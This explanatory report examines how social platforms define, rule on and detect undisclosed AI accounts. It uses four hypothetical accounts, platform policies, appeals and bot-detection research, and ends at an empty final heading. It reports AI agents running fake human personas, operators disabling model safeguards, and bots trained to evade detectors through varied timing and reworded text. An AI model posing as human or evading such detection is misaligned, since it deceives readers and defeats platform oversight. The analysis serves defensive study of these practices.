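# Platform enforcement against undisclosed AI accounts

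## What counts as an undisclosed AI account

An undisclosed AI account is a social media account whose posts come wholly or mostly from an AI system and that lets readers believe a person is writing them. Some of these accounts push political messages, while others sell products or flirt with strangers for money. Platforms such as Facebook, X and Reddit prohibit many of them. The platforms search for these accounts, label or remove them, and sometimes demand proof that a person is present. California passed a law on bot disclosure in 2018, and the European Union and China have since adopted their own disclosure requirements. If platforms enforce their rules well enough, such laws may add little. Judging whether they do requires clear definitions, because "bot", "fake account" and "AI account" overlap only partly.

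### Software, authorship and disclosure

The word "bot" causes most of the confusion. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces its use for search engine crawlers, chatbots, malware-controlled computers, automated social media accounts and, in loose press coverage, people paid to post under false names. It points out that the popular claim that bots make up more than half of web traffic refers to crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with anyone on social networks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, an analysis of a 2025 bill on bot disclosure, still opens its discussion of social media with a similar figure, 50% of all internet activity, though it notes that the total includes scrapers.

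Whether software operates an account, whether AI writes its text, and whether readers know about either are independent questions. If software logs in, posts, replies and follows, the account is a bot, or automated account, whether or not it uses generative AI. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company near St Petersburg, allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under invented names. Journalists wrote about "Russian bots", but people did much of the posting by hand.

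Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is the opposite case. Only AI agents, which are AI systems that can operate software and complete tasks on their own, may post there, while people can only watch. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports over 25,000 agent accounts and 119,677 posts for the first archived week. Software carries out all the activity on these accounts, and the site's rule discloses this to visitors. However, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed 228,684 Moltbook posts and described the agents as typically having human operators who configure and oversee them. An account's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, regardless of who or what writes its posts.

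Whether an account does harm is a separate question. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) classified accounts separately by intent and by imitation of human behaviour, because helpful accounts can be as human-like as harmful ones. Disclosure concerns imitation, so an account that gives sound medical advice in the voice of an invented nurse still misleads its readers about who is talking.

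### Four test accounts

Four imaginary accounts show where the lines fall.

Account A is a declared utility bot. A script posts a town's river level every hour, and the operator discloses this in the profile. According to *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), the operator of such a bot on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, would tick "This is a bot account", describe the bot's purpose and name its owner. Reddit introduced labels for bots in 2026.

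Account B belongs to a structural engineer in Lisbon who drafts posts with AI. She types rough notes in Portuguese, a chatbot turns them into fluent English, and she changes a sentence or two before posting under her own name.

Account C belongs to an invented persona, "Dana, nurse and mother of two", with an AI-made face and AI-written opinions. An employee of a marketing firm reads each post and publishes it. Some real accounts are similar. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) reports on a Guardian investigation into brands that promote products through AI-generated influencers. In politics, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with fictional analysts and former officials, who had AI-generated profile photos and spoke to camera in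 videos.

Account D is an AI agent that posts as if human, without supervision. Its operator gives it a login and tells it to praise a candidate the way a local football fan would. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the nearest real case. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to AI agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. About 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which IntelEye says had little success. The company also says this was defensive research and denies running influence campaigns.

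| Account | Does software operate it? | Does AI write the posts? | Do readers know? | Undisclosed AI account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declared utility bot | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No |
| B: person drafting with AI | No | Partly or mostly | Usually not | Depends on AI's share of the writing |
| C: invented persona, human approval | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Yes |
| D: unsupervised agent posing as human | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

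C and D matter most because readers judge a post partly by who wrote it. They treat a nurse's complaint about a hospital as testimony, and they count forty neighbours who agree with her as forty people. In C and D, the nurse and the neighbours don't exist. D can also publish more posts than C, because a person has to approve C's posts.

The two can look identical from the outside. Arntz (2026) found in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* that personalised replies and voice notes make it hard to tell whether a human, a chatbot or an agent is answering. The difference can still determine whether a rule applies. The amendments to the California bill would have limited its duties to bots that operate autonomously and that a reasonable person could take for human. D fits that definition, but Dana, with her bored approver, probably would not. A platform rule against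 automation has the same gap, because software need not operate account C at all.

B is the hard case. If AI produces most of the engineer's posts and she doesn't disclose it, she meets the definition of an undisclosed AI account. But she is a real person who holds those views, and anyone who objects to them can challenge her. It is also unclear where "mostly" begins. Researchers had the same difficulty with "cyborgs", accounts that mix automation with human control. Gorwa and Guilbeault noted that nobody had settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or whether scheduling posts was enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues that boundaries of this kind lead to "murky line-drawing".

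The text of the posts doesn't help much either, because the same model may write for both the engineer and Dana. They differ in whether the person in the profile exists, and the posts can't establish that. A strict rule on AI-written text would catch many people who write in a second language, while a loose one would give Dana's operator the excuse that the firm only used AI for drafting.

### From scripted spam to agents

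Spammers automated their messages before social networks existed. Twitter, founded in 2006, made automation easy by giving outside developers an open programming interface through which software could post directly. Gorwa and Guilbeault date one of the earliest political uses to 2010, when a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. A year later, bots in Russia flooded the hashtags that activists were using.

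The 2016 US presidential election made the subject famous. *Social Bots* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017) cites a widely repeated estimate by the researchers Bessi and Ferrara that bots posted nearly 19% of election-related tweets. The figure is less precise than it looks, because researchers train bot detectors on accounts that human coders have labeled as bots or people, and the coders cannot be sure their labels are right.

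Bots of that period wrote badly. Grimme and colleagues used no more than 30 lines of code to build a bot that answered tweets, and they ran an experiment with 30 bots that were more elaborate and imitated human behaviour. Software could keep plausible hours, pause as if asleep, and follow people to gain followers in return, but the researchers treated generating credible text as an unsolved problem. To keep costs down, they advised letting software handle the behaviour and having people write the text. Account C reverses this arrangement, with AI writing the text and a person supervising the posting.

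Bots that use language models can follow the context of a conversation and argue back, rather than repeat set messages as scripted bots do. In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues wrote a program that logged in to platforms through an ordinary web browser and posted text and images from OpenAI's models. They opened the accounts by hand to get around email checks and the puzzles meant to stop software from registering.

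By 2026, AI agents were also opening the accounts. According to the New York Times text reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel used hundreds of agents to create networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and fill them with false posts. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The same text describes the campaigns as crude.

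A month before that investigation, Meta reported that it had found some generative AI in every covert influence network it described, but had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. The two findings are compatible. Accounts like D existed by the autumn of 2026, but their use for influence work was still immature. Meta can count only the networks it has noticed, however.

Consumer products are heading the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced "dots", always-on agents that use apps the user connects and act on their own within limits the user defines. ChatGPT has no logins for social platforms, but it can publish to a social account through a connected tool, according to Blotato, which sells posting software. Many agents on social platforms will never post anything. For example, *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reported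 that Meta's agent Muse came to Instagram in November to sort users' saved content. But where an agent can post, an invented persona may move from C to D when the user changes a setting so that posts no longer need their approval.

### Who can act, and in what order

The operator knows what the account is and could end the deception by adding one line to the profile, but the operators of C and D have strong reasons not to.

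The company that develops an AI model may notice what its customers are making with it. Meta, for example, found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI. Platforms largely lose this help when an operator downloads an open model and runs it privately.

The platform holds the login records, device data and network addresses, and it controls the account. On Reddit and Mastodon, volunteer moderators also do much of the enforcement. They have less information, and Radivojevic and colleagues doubted that people who struggle to recognise AI-written posts could catch many of the bots behind them. The state is usually the last to act, but it can impose fines and compel people to hand over evidence. The amended California bill would have let the Attorney General and district, county and city lawyers enforce it.

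Enforcement against a single account has five steps: rule, detection, challenge, penalty and legal action. For the football fan in account D, the platform first needs a rule that covers the account. Then a user, a moderator or an automated system has to notice something odd. The platform may next require human verification, which checks that a person is behind the account but need not reveal who the person is. If nobody passes the check, the platform can label, suspend or remove the account, or shadowban it, which hides its posts from others without telling the operator. Finally, the platform or a public authority can send the operator a legal demand or sue.

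Accounts escape enforcement at every step. Dana passes human verification because the marketing employee behind it is human. Removing an account does little damage if the operator can replace it cheaply, and replacements are available. Meta reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing to use once they had aged. Nobody can sue an operator without first identifying it.

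### Five tasks for a disclosure regime

Comparing a platform with a state requires looking at more than how each handles a single account. Any disclosure regime, private or public, has to set a rule, find undisclosed AI accounts, identify their operators, impose penalties and be accountable to the public.

Setting a rule means deciding cases like B and C beforehand, in words an operator can follow. Finding the account depends on data that platforms hold and outsiders mostly lack. Gorwa and Guilbeault observed that academics could not see the network addresses or sign-in emails behind an account, and that governments had access problems too. Identifying the operator is a separate task, since a platform can delete the football fan account without learning who set it up. In several of its cases, Meta named a country and referred to "individuals" there without identifying them. The penalty then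 has to reach the operator, who can buy another account if the platform only removes the first.

Public accountability means that people can learn the rule, see how the enforcer applies it and contest mistakes. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe how Twitter removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism, without explanation and left up the accounts the bot was pursuing. Hostile users had flagged the bot, and its removal appeared to be automatic. Government enforcement would not necessarily be more accountable. At the time, Vietnam's government was pressing Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had criticised it.

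## What platform rules forbid and how they punish

Platforms mostly deal with undisclosed AI accounts through rules they wrote for automated posting, people who lie about who they are, or realistic AI-generated images and video. Instagram came closest to a rule covering whole accounts in August 2026, when it announced a label for AI-generated profiles. On other platforms, an account like Dana's has to break some other rule before the platform can act.

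### Rules on automation

LinkedIn had the bluntest rule when Radivojevic and colleagues read the policies of eight platforms in 2024. It prohibited members from using bots or other automated methods to access the service, add contacts or send messages, and threatened to restrict or close the accounts of those who did. TikTok also prohibited bots. Bans like these apply whether or not an account deceives anyone, so they cover A, the river-level bot that misleads nobody, as well as D, the unsupervised football fan. Dana's employee, who pastes in each post by hand, doesn't break them.

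X permits automation, but only through its API, the official interface through which outside software reads and posts. An operator who instead scripts the website, so that software clicks through the pages as a person would, risks permanent suspension under X's *Automation rules* (2026). If the operator uses the API, X can slow or cut off the developer's access as well as suspend the account. X also bans automated likes, and automated replies to strangers found by keyword search. An operator needs X's written approval before running an AI reply bot.

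X also requires developers to disclose their bots. Under its developer guidelines, they must switch on an "Automated" label on the bot's profile, state in the bio that the account is a bot and who operates it, and link it to an account that a person manages. The same guidelines prohibit bots from impersonating humans or hiding what they are, even if they have approval for AI replies.

The labeling requirement is easy to miss, though, because the Automation rules, which X updated in April 2026, do not mention the label. X's *About automated account labels*, a help page for ordinary users, attributes the requirement to those rules and still describes the label as something an account gets after joining a "test group". Developers have to consult the developer guidelines to learn what X now expects.

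Meta's wording has become milder. In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues found that Meta said it would restrict or disable accounts created or used by scripted means. In the current version of Meta's *Account Integrity*, scripting is one of several situations in which the company "may request additional information" about an account, unless the software goes through authorised routes. Meta can still disable a scripted account if it breaks another rule.

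Each Mastodon server makes its own rules. On mastodon.social, the server that Radivojevic and colleagues used, new users had to agree to disclose any use of generative AI, in addition to the rules on declaring bots. That requirement applies to B, the engineer who drafts with a chatbot, even though rules on automation do not.

### Reddit's name tags

Reddit long let its communities, called subreddits, decide most of these questions for themselves. In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues found no strict sitewide policy on bots or AI-written posts. On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced one for bots in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Social Media Today links the change to a scandal a year earlier, when University of Zurich researchers revealed that they had tested how well AI accounts could persuade Reddit users who didn't know the accounts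 were run by AI.

On 31 March, Reddit began labeling the profiles of automated accounts instead of the content that apps posted. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own developer tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that their developers registered or that Reddit identified. Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified and asked developers to register the rest. It offered a possible "porting bounty" to apps that registered before the end of June.

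Reddit also encourages people to keep automation and personal use in separate accounts, because the label applies to the whole account. Huffman told users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", but that won't always be true. PPC Land (2026) gives the example of a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment in an ordinary browser. If the account shows signs of automation, it could get the label, and readers would mistake a person for a machine. Huffman acknowledged the problem and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those that a person still controls.

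The operator of the football fan account will not register it. An automated account that Reddit catches without the label faces restrictions or a ban, and Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person runs a suspicious account.

Huffman declined to set a sitewide rule on AI-written text. He called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". PPC Land reports that he said Reddit's current focus was on whether a human stands behind the account, not which tools that human uses. Communities can still set their own standards, and some may forbid AI-written posts. The engineer could therefore publish the same paragraph in two subreddits, and a moderator in one could rightly delete it under that community's rules.

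This policy is even better for Dana than for the engineer, because the March announcement doesn't require the human behind her account to be a nurse. A subreddit that bans AI text could remove her posts if its moderators recognised them as AI-written, but she passes the new test on the rest of the site.

### Rules on identity

Dana's account would break Facebook's rules even if the marketing employee wrote every word herself. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* requires each Facebook user to have one account, under the name they go by in everyday life, and prohibits accounts that represent a fictional character or any other non-human entity. The policy also bars the river bot from having a personal account, so its operator would need to use a Page, the format Facebook provides for organisations and projects.

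Meta lets people use assumed names on Instagram and Threads but forbids them to misrepresent their identity in order to mislead others. It considers signs such as a misleading bio or location, repeated changes of name or age, and stock photographs.

X's *Authenticity* (2025) takes a similar approach. It does not require real names, and it lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes. It also permits social media managers to run accounts for clients. But it forbids "manufactured identities" used for disruptive or deceptive behaviour, and its examples include AI-generated profile photos. Because Dana doesn't exist, she is not a client, even if the firm behind her describes its employee as a social media manager.

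Banning only deceptive accounts protects people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as a nurse who uses a pseudonym to criticise her hospital from real experience. But someone at the platform then has to judge what an account is for, and the real nurse's profile may look nearly identical to an invented nurse's. Facebook's stricter rule is simpler to apply, but it also forbids the real nurse from using a pseudonym.

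Meta's separate rule for groups of accounts, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines the offence as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups under the same control. Dana alone would not qualify, but forty invented neighbours who all agree with her would. Meta has dropped the popularity of content and the ownership of an account from the list of things a network may not deceive people about. The list now covers the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity that the accounts represent, so the invented neighbours still break the rule.

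### Labels for AI-made media and profiles

Rules on AI-made media apply to individual posts. In 2024, TikTok's guidelines required a label on AI-generated content that showed realistic scenes or people, and TikTok could remove such content if it was unlabeled. Meta requires labels on Facebook, Instagram and Threads for content such as a realistic video of people walking around a market, an audio file of two people talking, or a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. Meta used to exempt images. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending unlabeled AI content that depicts realistic people and scenes. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this change covers images as well as video.

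None of these rules covers written text. If Dana posts an AI-made video of a crowded hospital corridor, she has to label the video, but her AI-written complaint about the hospital needs no label. A real nurse who illustrates her own complaint with a realistic AI picture has to label the picture. Both posts carry the same label, so readers can't use it to tell which nurse is real.

Instagram's profile label addresses that gap. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026), Instagram announced on 31 August that it was renaming its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and would limit recommendations for AI-generated influencers who don't disclose what they are. This rule covers who is speaking, which readers of Dana's posts need to know.

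However, it fits awkwardly with Meta's ban on misleading identities. An unlabeled Dana on Instagram seems to break both rules, and her penalty may depend on which one a reviewer applies. She loses recommendations under the label rule, but Meta can disable her account under the identity rule.

### The four accounts under each type of rule

The table applies each type of rule to the four test accounts. The entries for LinkedIn, TikTok and Mastodon reflect their rules in 2024.

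| Type of rule | Where | A: declared bot | B: person drafting with AI | C: Dana, with human approval | D: unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automation | LinkedIn, TikTok | Breaks it | Complies | Complies if a person does the posting | Breaks it |
| Automation only through approved routes | X; Meta may ask questions otherwise | Complies if it uses them | Complies | Complies if a person does the posting | Breaks it if it scripts the website |
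| Compulsory bot label | X, Reddit, Mastodon | Complies once labeled | Complies | Complies if a person does the posting | Breaks it |
| Everyday names only | Facebook | Needs a Page | Complies | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Ban on deceptive identity | X, Instagram, Threads | Complies | Complies | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Label on realistic AI media | Instagram, TikTok | Rarely relevant | Text needs no label | Applies to her pictures and videos | Applies to any pictures and videos |
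| Label on AI-generated profiles | Instagram | Not relevant | Not relevant | Breaks it | Unclear if it only comments |
| Ban on AI-written text | Some subreddits | Usually complies | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

If D's operator hires a person to do the posting, D complies with every rule on automation, just as Dana does. Those rules would then slow the operator down without requiring disclosure.

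Dana's account breaks the rules on identity and, on Instagram, the rule on profile labels. To apply these rules, a platform has to establish that a nurse called Dana does not exist, which is much harder than detecting that software is clicking through a website. Bans on AI text also cover her account, but they treat her and the engineer alike.

### From a label to the removal of a network

Labels are the mildest measure, and operators mostly apply them to their own accounts. An operator who is honest about running a bot loses little by labeling it, but Dana's operator will wait until the platform imposes a measure.

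The next step is to reduce an account's reach. X can keep posts out of search results, trends and the main timelines, push replies down a thread, or make a post discoverable only on its author's profile. X does not promise in this policy to tell users when it does this, and doing it without telling them is shadowbanning. Instagram penalizes undisclosed AI profiles by limiting how widely it recommends them. That could hurt an influencer who depends on new followers, but it would probably have little effect on the football fan, who comments under other people's posts.

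Instagram does tell users about some of these limits through a tool called Account Status, which also takes appeals. *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators*, a London School of Economics news item, describes a study of how pole dancing creators fared with the tool. One of the researchers concluded that it "appears merely performative". People whom Instagram mistakes for AI profiles may have to rely on the same tool, although the study did not examine such cases.

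A platform may ask for information before or instead of imposing a penalty. X can lock an account until its user provides a phone number or solves a puzzle. Facebook asks for more information before it acts against a false name or a fictional character.

If that doesn't work, the platform can restrict what the account does. Meta's system is the best documented because the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described it in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones take away features for increasingly long periods. Strikes expire after a year. Facebook also suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods, but Instagram does not. The Board complained that the restrictions Instagram applies before it disables an account are not public.

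The case before the Board shows that these restrictions can have little effect. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted threats against a journalist, among many other violations. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live, a penalty Dana wouldn't notice.

Another reason strikes suit undisclosed AI accounts poorly is that Meta issues them for posts that break a rule, and each of Dana's posts may be unobjectionable on its own. The deception is in the profile, so Meta would have to use its rules on identity or networks, or its label requirement, instead of strikes.

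Meta can suspend an account in two ways. It applies rules at scale to suspend accounts that reach a set number of strikes, and it can suspend an account immediately for an extreme violation after assessing the case individually. Its examples of extreme violations include child sexual exploitation, threats of serious violence and dealing in high-risk drugs, but not deception about being human. X permanently suspends accounts when it first detects a severe violation, but it may delete posts or temporarily lock the account for a first or isolated offence. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no intermediate penalty for extreme violations, and suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating circumstances.

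The heaviest penalty is removing a whole network. When Meta finds one, it removes the fake accounts, Pages and groups involved, but it may spare genuine communities that the operators had infiltrated. It can also disable other accounts owned by someone whose account it has disabled. X reserves the right to do the same, regardless of when the other accounts were created, though it may let a user who ran too many accounts choose one to keep. For someone who runs forty personas, this is the only penalty that affects more than one of them at a time, and it works only if the platform can link the accounts.

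Who decides on a penalty depends on the platform and the type of penalty. Meta uses both automated systems and human reviewers. Its internal experts handled the threats against the journalist only after she complained to Meta employees she knew. Reddit decides on sitewide bans, while volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules, including any ban on AI text. X does not say in its Authenticity policy whether a person or a program chooses the penalty.

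### Appeals and wrongful suspensions

Meta commits to notifying users each time it removes content and, in most cases, to explaining the violation and any restriction. Creators whom Instagram penalises for unlabelled AI content can request a review, and Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right". X's Authenticity policy allows appeals but covers them in a single sentence, which sets no deadline and does not promise that a person will read the appeal. Users in the European Union also have a legal right to be given reasons for a platform's decision and to appeal it.

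Many users say these promises fail in practice. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Many said they could not appeal or never received an explanation. Some believed software had decided their appeals as well. Others had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, but got no useful help. Some of them then lost the new account because Meta bans people from coming back after a removal.

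These people chose to write in, and the Board did not check their stories individually. Many of the complaints were about accusations of posting child abuse material, not of being a bot. Still, anyone Meta mistakes for a bot would depend on the same appeals. The Board has no authority to hear appeals from users who have lost an account, and it could rule on this case only because Meta referred it. The Board recommended that platforms give detailed reasons, let users explain themselves in writing and prioritise human review in borderline cases.

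There are fewer detailed reports of people losing an account specifically because they were suspected of being bots. PPC Land describes a commenter on Reddit's announcement who said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and that sending video recordings of herself had not restored it. She also said she had found no way to reach a human. This is one person's story, without Instagram's side. If she is right, even convincing evidence that she was human did not help, because no person reviewed it.

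X also holds users responsible for any outside application they connect to their account. It may filter a user's posts from search, or suspend the user, for what a scheduling tool did, even if the user has forgotten authorising it.

Reddit's new system counts user reports as evidence that an account is a bot, including informal comments that accuse someone of being one. PPC Land describes the worry that users could make such accusations against people with unpopular views, who would then have to prove they are human. Huffman's original post did not describe specific safeguards against this. Hostile reports have worked before, when users got ImpostorBuster removed from Twitter by flagging it.

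## How platforms detect automated accounts

No single signal proves that software or AI is behind an account, so platforms combine several: sign-up data, device and network records, the timing of actions, links to other accounts, the text of posts, user reports and human review. Engineers developed most of these signals to find automation. They work less well on D, the unsupervised agent posing as a football fan, than on older bots. Several barely work on C, Dana's account, because a marketing employee operates it by hand.

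### Sign-up, device and network

When someone opens an account, the platform can check the email address, ask for a phone number, or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people should solve more easily than software. These checks mainly make it harder to open accounts in bulk. A spammer with ten thousand accounts needs thousands of phone numbers, while an ordinary user needs one. According to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit also examines signals "right when an account is created" so that it can stop suspicious accounts before they post.

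Dana's operator needs only one account, and the employee can answer the phone and solve the puzzle. A person can also open the account before the agent takes over, as Radivojevic and colleagues did for the bots in their test of eight platforms. Operators who buy existing accounts, as IntelEye did, skip the sign-up checks.

The platform collects device and network signals at every later login, recording the network address, the type of device and browser, and a rough location. These can reveal that one phone serves forty accounts, or that an account with a Lisbon profile always connects from a data centre in another country. This works best against operators with many accounts. Dana is harder to spot because the logins come from an ordinary office computer, and the firm may run real clients' accounts on the same machine, which X allows. D is easier to spot if its agent runs on a rented server,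 but that clue will probably become less useful as more people let agents handle their own accounts, because honest users will then connect from servers too.

### Timing and links between accounts

Platforms can also look for patterns that people rarely keep up, such as posting around the clock or replying within a second. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of regularity by writing each account's history as a string of letters (O for an original post, R for a repost, P for a reply) and compressing it like a computer file. Repetitive strings shrink more than varied ones, so high compression suggests a program.

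Classification by activity patterns alone was 88% accurate in a dataset built around a real botnet from 2023. In a second dataset, where researchers had simulated bots driven by language models, accuracy was only 55%, little better than guessing. An agent like D can vary what it does, and Dana's posts follow the working day of the employee who publishes them.

Bots can also learn from detectors. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied 80 bots controlled by programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program earned points when its bots gained human followers or changed opinions, and lost points when a detector suspended one of its bots. This scoring rewards a program for varying when and how often its bots post.

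Links between accounts are harder to hide, because an operator usually wants the accounts to work together. The best-known example is "fox8", a botnet (a group of accounts under common control) that Yang and Menczer found on Twitter (*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, 2023). Its accounts promoted cryptocurrency and suspicious websites, apparently using text from ChatGPT, and many posted stolen selfies.

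Researchers found one network of bots because its operator carelessly let some of them post ChatGPT's refusals, which often began with "as an AI language model". The researchers searched for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and by following those links the researchers found 1,140 accounts.

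Botometer, a widely used detector that analyses over 1,000 features of an account, recognised almost none of these accounts as bots, but they were easier to distinguish as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, and that number varied much less than it does among ordinary users. Two accounts in the botnet were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two from a comparison group of accounts that had posted the same phrase.

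Dana has no such links if she is the firm's only persona. Her forty invented neighbours have them, but a language model can word each neighbour's complaint differently, so the platform can't rely on searching for copied text. Yang and Menczer also warned that signals that expose one botnet, such as shared websites, may not expose another.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates from the wording of a post whether a language model wrote it. This should be the most important signal for Dana, since AI writes her posts as well as D's.

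Early classifiers of AI-written text did badly on social media, where posts are short and researchers lacked realistic examples for training. Yang and Menczer tried GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the fox8 tweets, and it gave scores near zero even to tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's classifier did better, but the company later withdrew it as unreliable.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) generated examples of bot messages by imitating real people. They collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages from 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users. A language model first wrote a short description of each user, based on past conversations. Another model was given this description and a discussion the user had joined, and wrote a message the user might have posted there. In some runs, it was also shown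 how the user had behaved in five similar discussions. The researchers trained their classifiers on the resulting 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages.

Researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it would rate a random AI-written message as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the researchers' own data, the best classifier reached 0.97 for single messages. On tweets from the fox8 accounts and from real people, their best score was 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for detectors from other researchers. Averaging the scores of all of an account's tweets raised the best result to 0.99, and using just 20 tweets per account still gave about 0.97.

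Averaging helps platforms because they hold an account's whole history. It helps less against an account that posts rarely, as Dana's may if her approver is busy. Scores also fell for messages under 50 characters, for text from the larger of the two models used, and for messages written by a model that had seen the user's earlier discussions. Operators at the end of 2026 have much stronger models than either. The fox8 accounts are also an easy test because they date from 2023 and gave themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that classifiers that do well on them may struggle with current bots.

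Other researchers have tried to keep up with bots by training the detector and the bot against each other. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes a detector that learned from successive versions of an improving bot and classified about 89% of accounts correctly.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would give the same score to a real engineer who drafts with a chatbot and an invented person whose text is written by one, so a platform could not use it to tell which of them is invented.

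### User reports and human review

Users sometimes notice what software misses, such as a supposed nurse who gets the layout of her own hospital wrong. La Gatta and colleagues measured how well users do this, using data from an experiment in which researchers recruited 225 people for a purpose-built social network that contained the 80 adaptive bots. Over five days, 86 participants were active. They could report suspicious accounts each day and earned a bonus for accurate reports, but nobody told them whether they had been right.

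The researchers scored reports with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if someone finds most of the bots and accuses few humans. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and other participants 0.15, perhaps because the bots argued about American politics. People with a master's degree or more scored 0.07, compared with 0.54 for the rest, but the latter group had just 14 members. The participants were also mostly young men from a paid online work site, so the differences between groups may not hold elsewhere.

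Combining the reports with AI predictions worked better than using either alone, which supports platforms' practice of treating reports as one signal among several. However, the participants knew they were looking for bots. People scrolling through a local hospital group have no particular reason to suspect Dana and may never report her. Those who do report an account may just dislike its opinions. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people tend to mistake accounts they disagree with for bots.

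A human reviewer can weigh all of this and read the account's history. Trokhymovych and colleagues want this review to happen before any punishment, and say that platforms should not use the team's classifiers for automatic bans. But review is slow and isn't a reliable last resort. Yang and Menczer found that even experts could not easily recognise a fox8 account on its own. A reviewer at a platform has better data, and may see that the football fan logs in from a rented server. For Dana, the reviewer would find an ordinary device and a person at the keyboard. To learn that the nurse doesn't exist, the reviewer would have to ask her for evidence or check facts outside the platform.

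### Reddit's spam system of July 2026

Reddit's newest system combines many of these signals. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the system's main target as stealth marketing by brands that want chatbots to mention them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT draw heavily on Reddit because people there appear to give honest opinions, so if Dana recommends a blood pressure monitor to other nurses on Reddit, her advice may also reach people who have never visited the site.

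Reddit's system starts with signals from when an account is created. Large language models then examine the account's activity for coordinated behaviour and artificial hype too subtle for Reddit's older tools to catch. For example, they can detect that differently worded posts are pushing the same product. If an account appears to be automated, Reddit requires proof that a person is behind it.

On 6 July, Reddit announced that each day its systems were preventing about 23 million views of spam, stopping about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancelling nearly two million fake votes, according to Ubergizmo's *Reddit Uses AI To Combat AI-Generated Fake Content* (2026). Votes decide which posts people see, so an operator can promote a post with accounts that never write anything.

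Press reports disagree about the trend in spam on Reddit. Reddit reported that users saw 20% less spam between January and March 2026. Ubergizmo and 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) report this as a drop from the previous three months, while Hutchinson reports it as a drop from the previous year. Hutchinson also takes the 23 million views as evidence of a significant increase in fake activity. But according to *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, Reddit attributed the higher number of detections mainly to better tools.

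Removal counts can't settle that disagreement, because they leave out both the spam that Reddit missed and the genuine posts that it removed by mistake. They also cover all kinds of spam, including spam that people type themselves, so they don't show how many undisclosed AI accounts Reddit finds. Even with the system in place, volunteer moderators still deal with more than half of the posts that break the rules, according to 中财网.

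### Why most flags can be wrong

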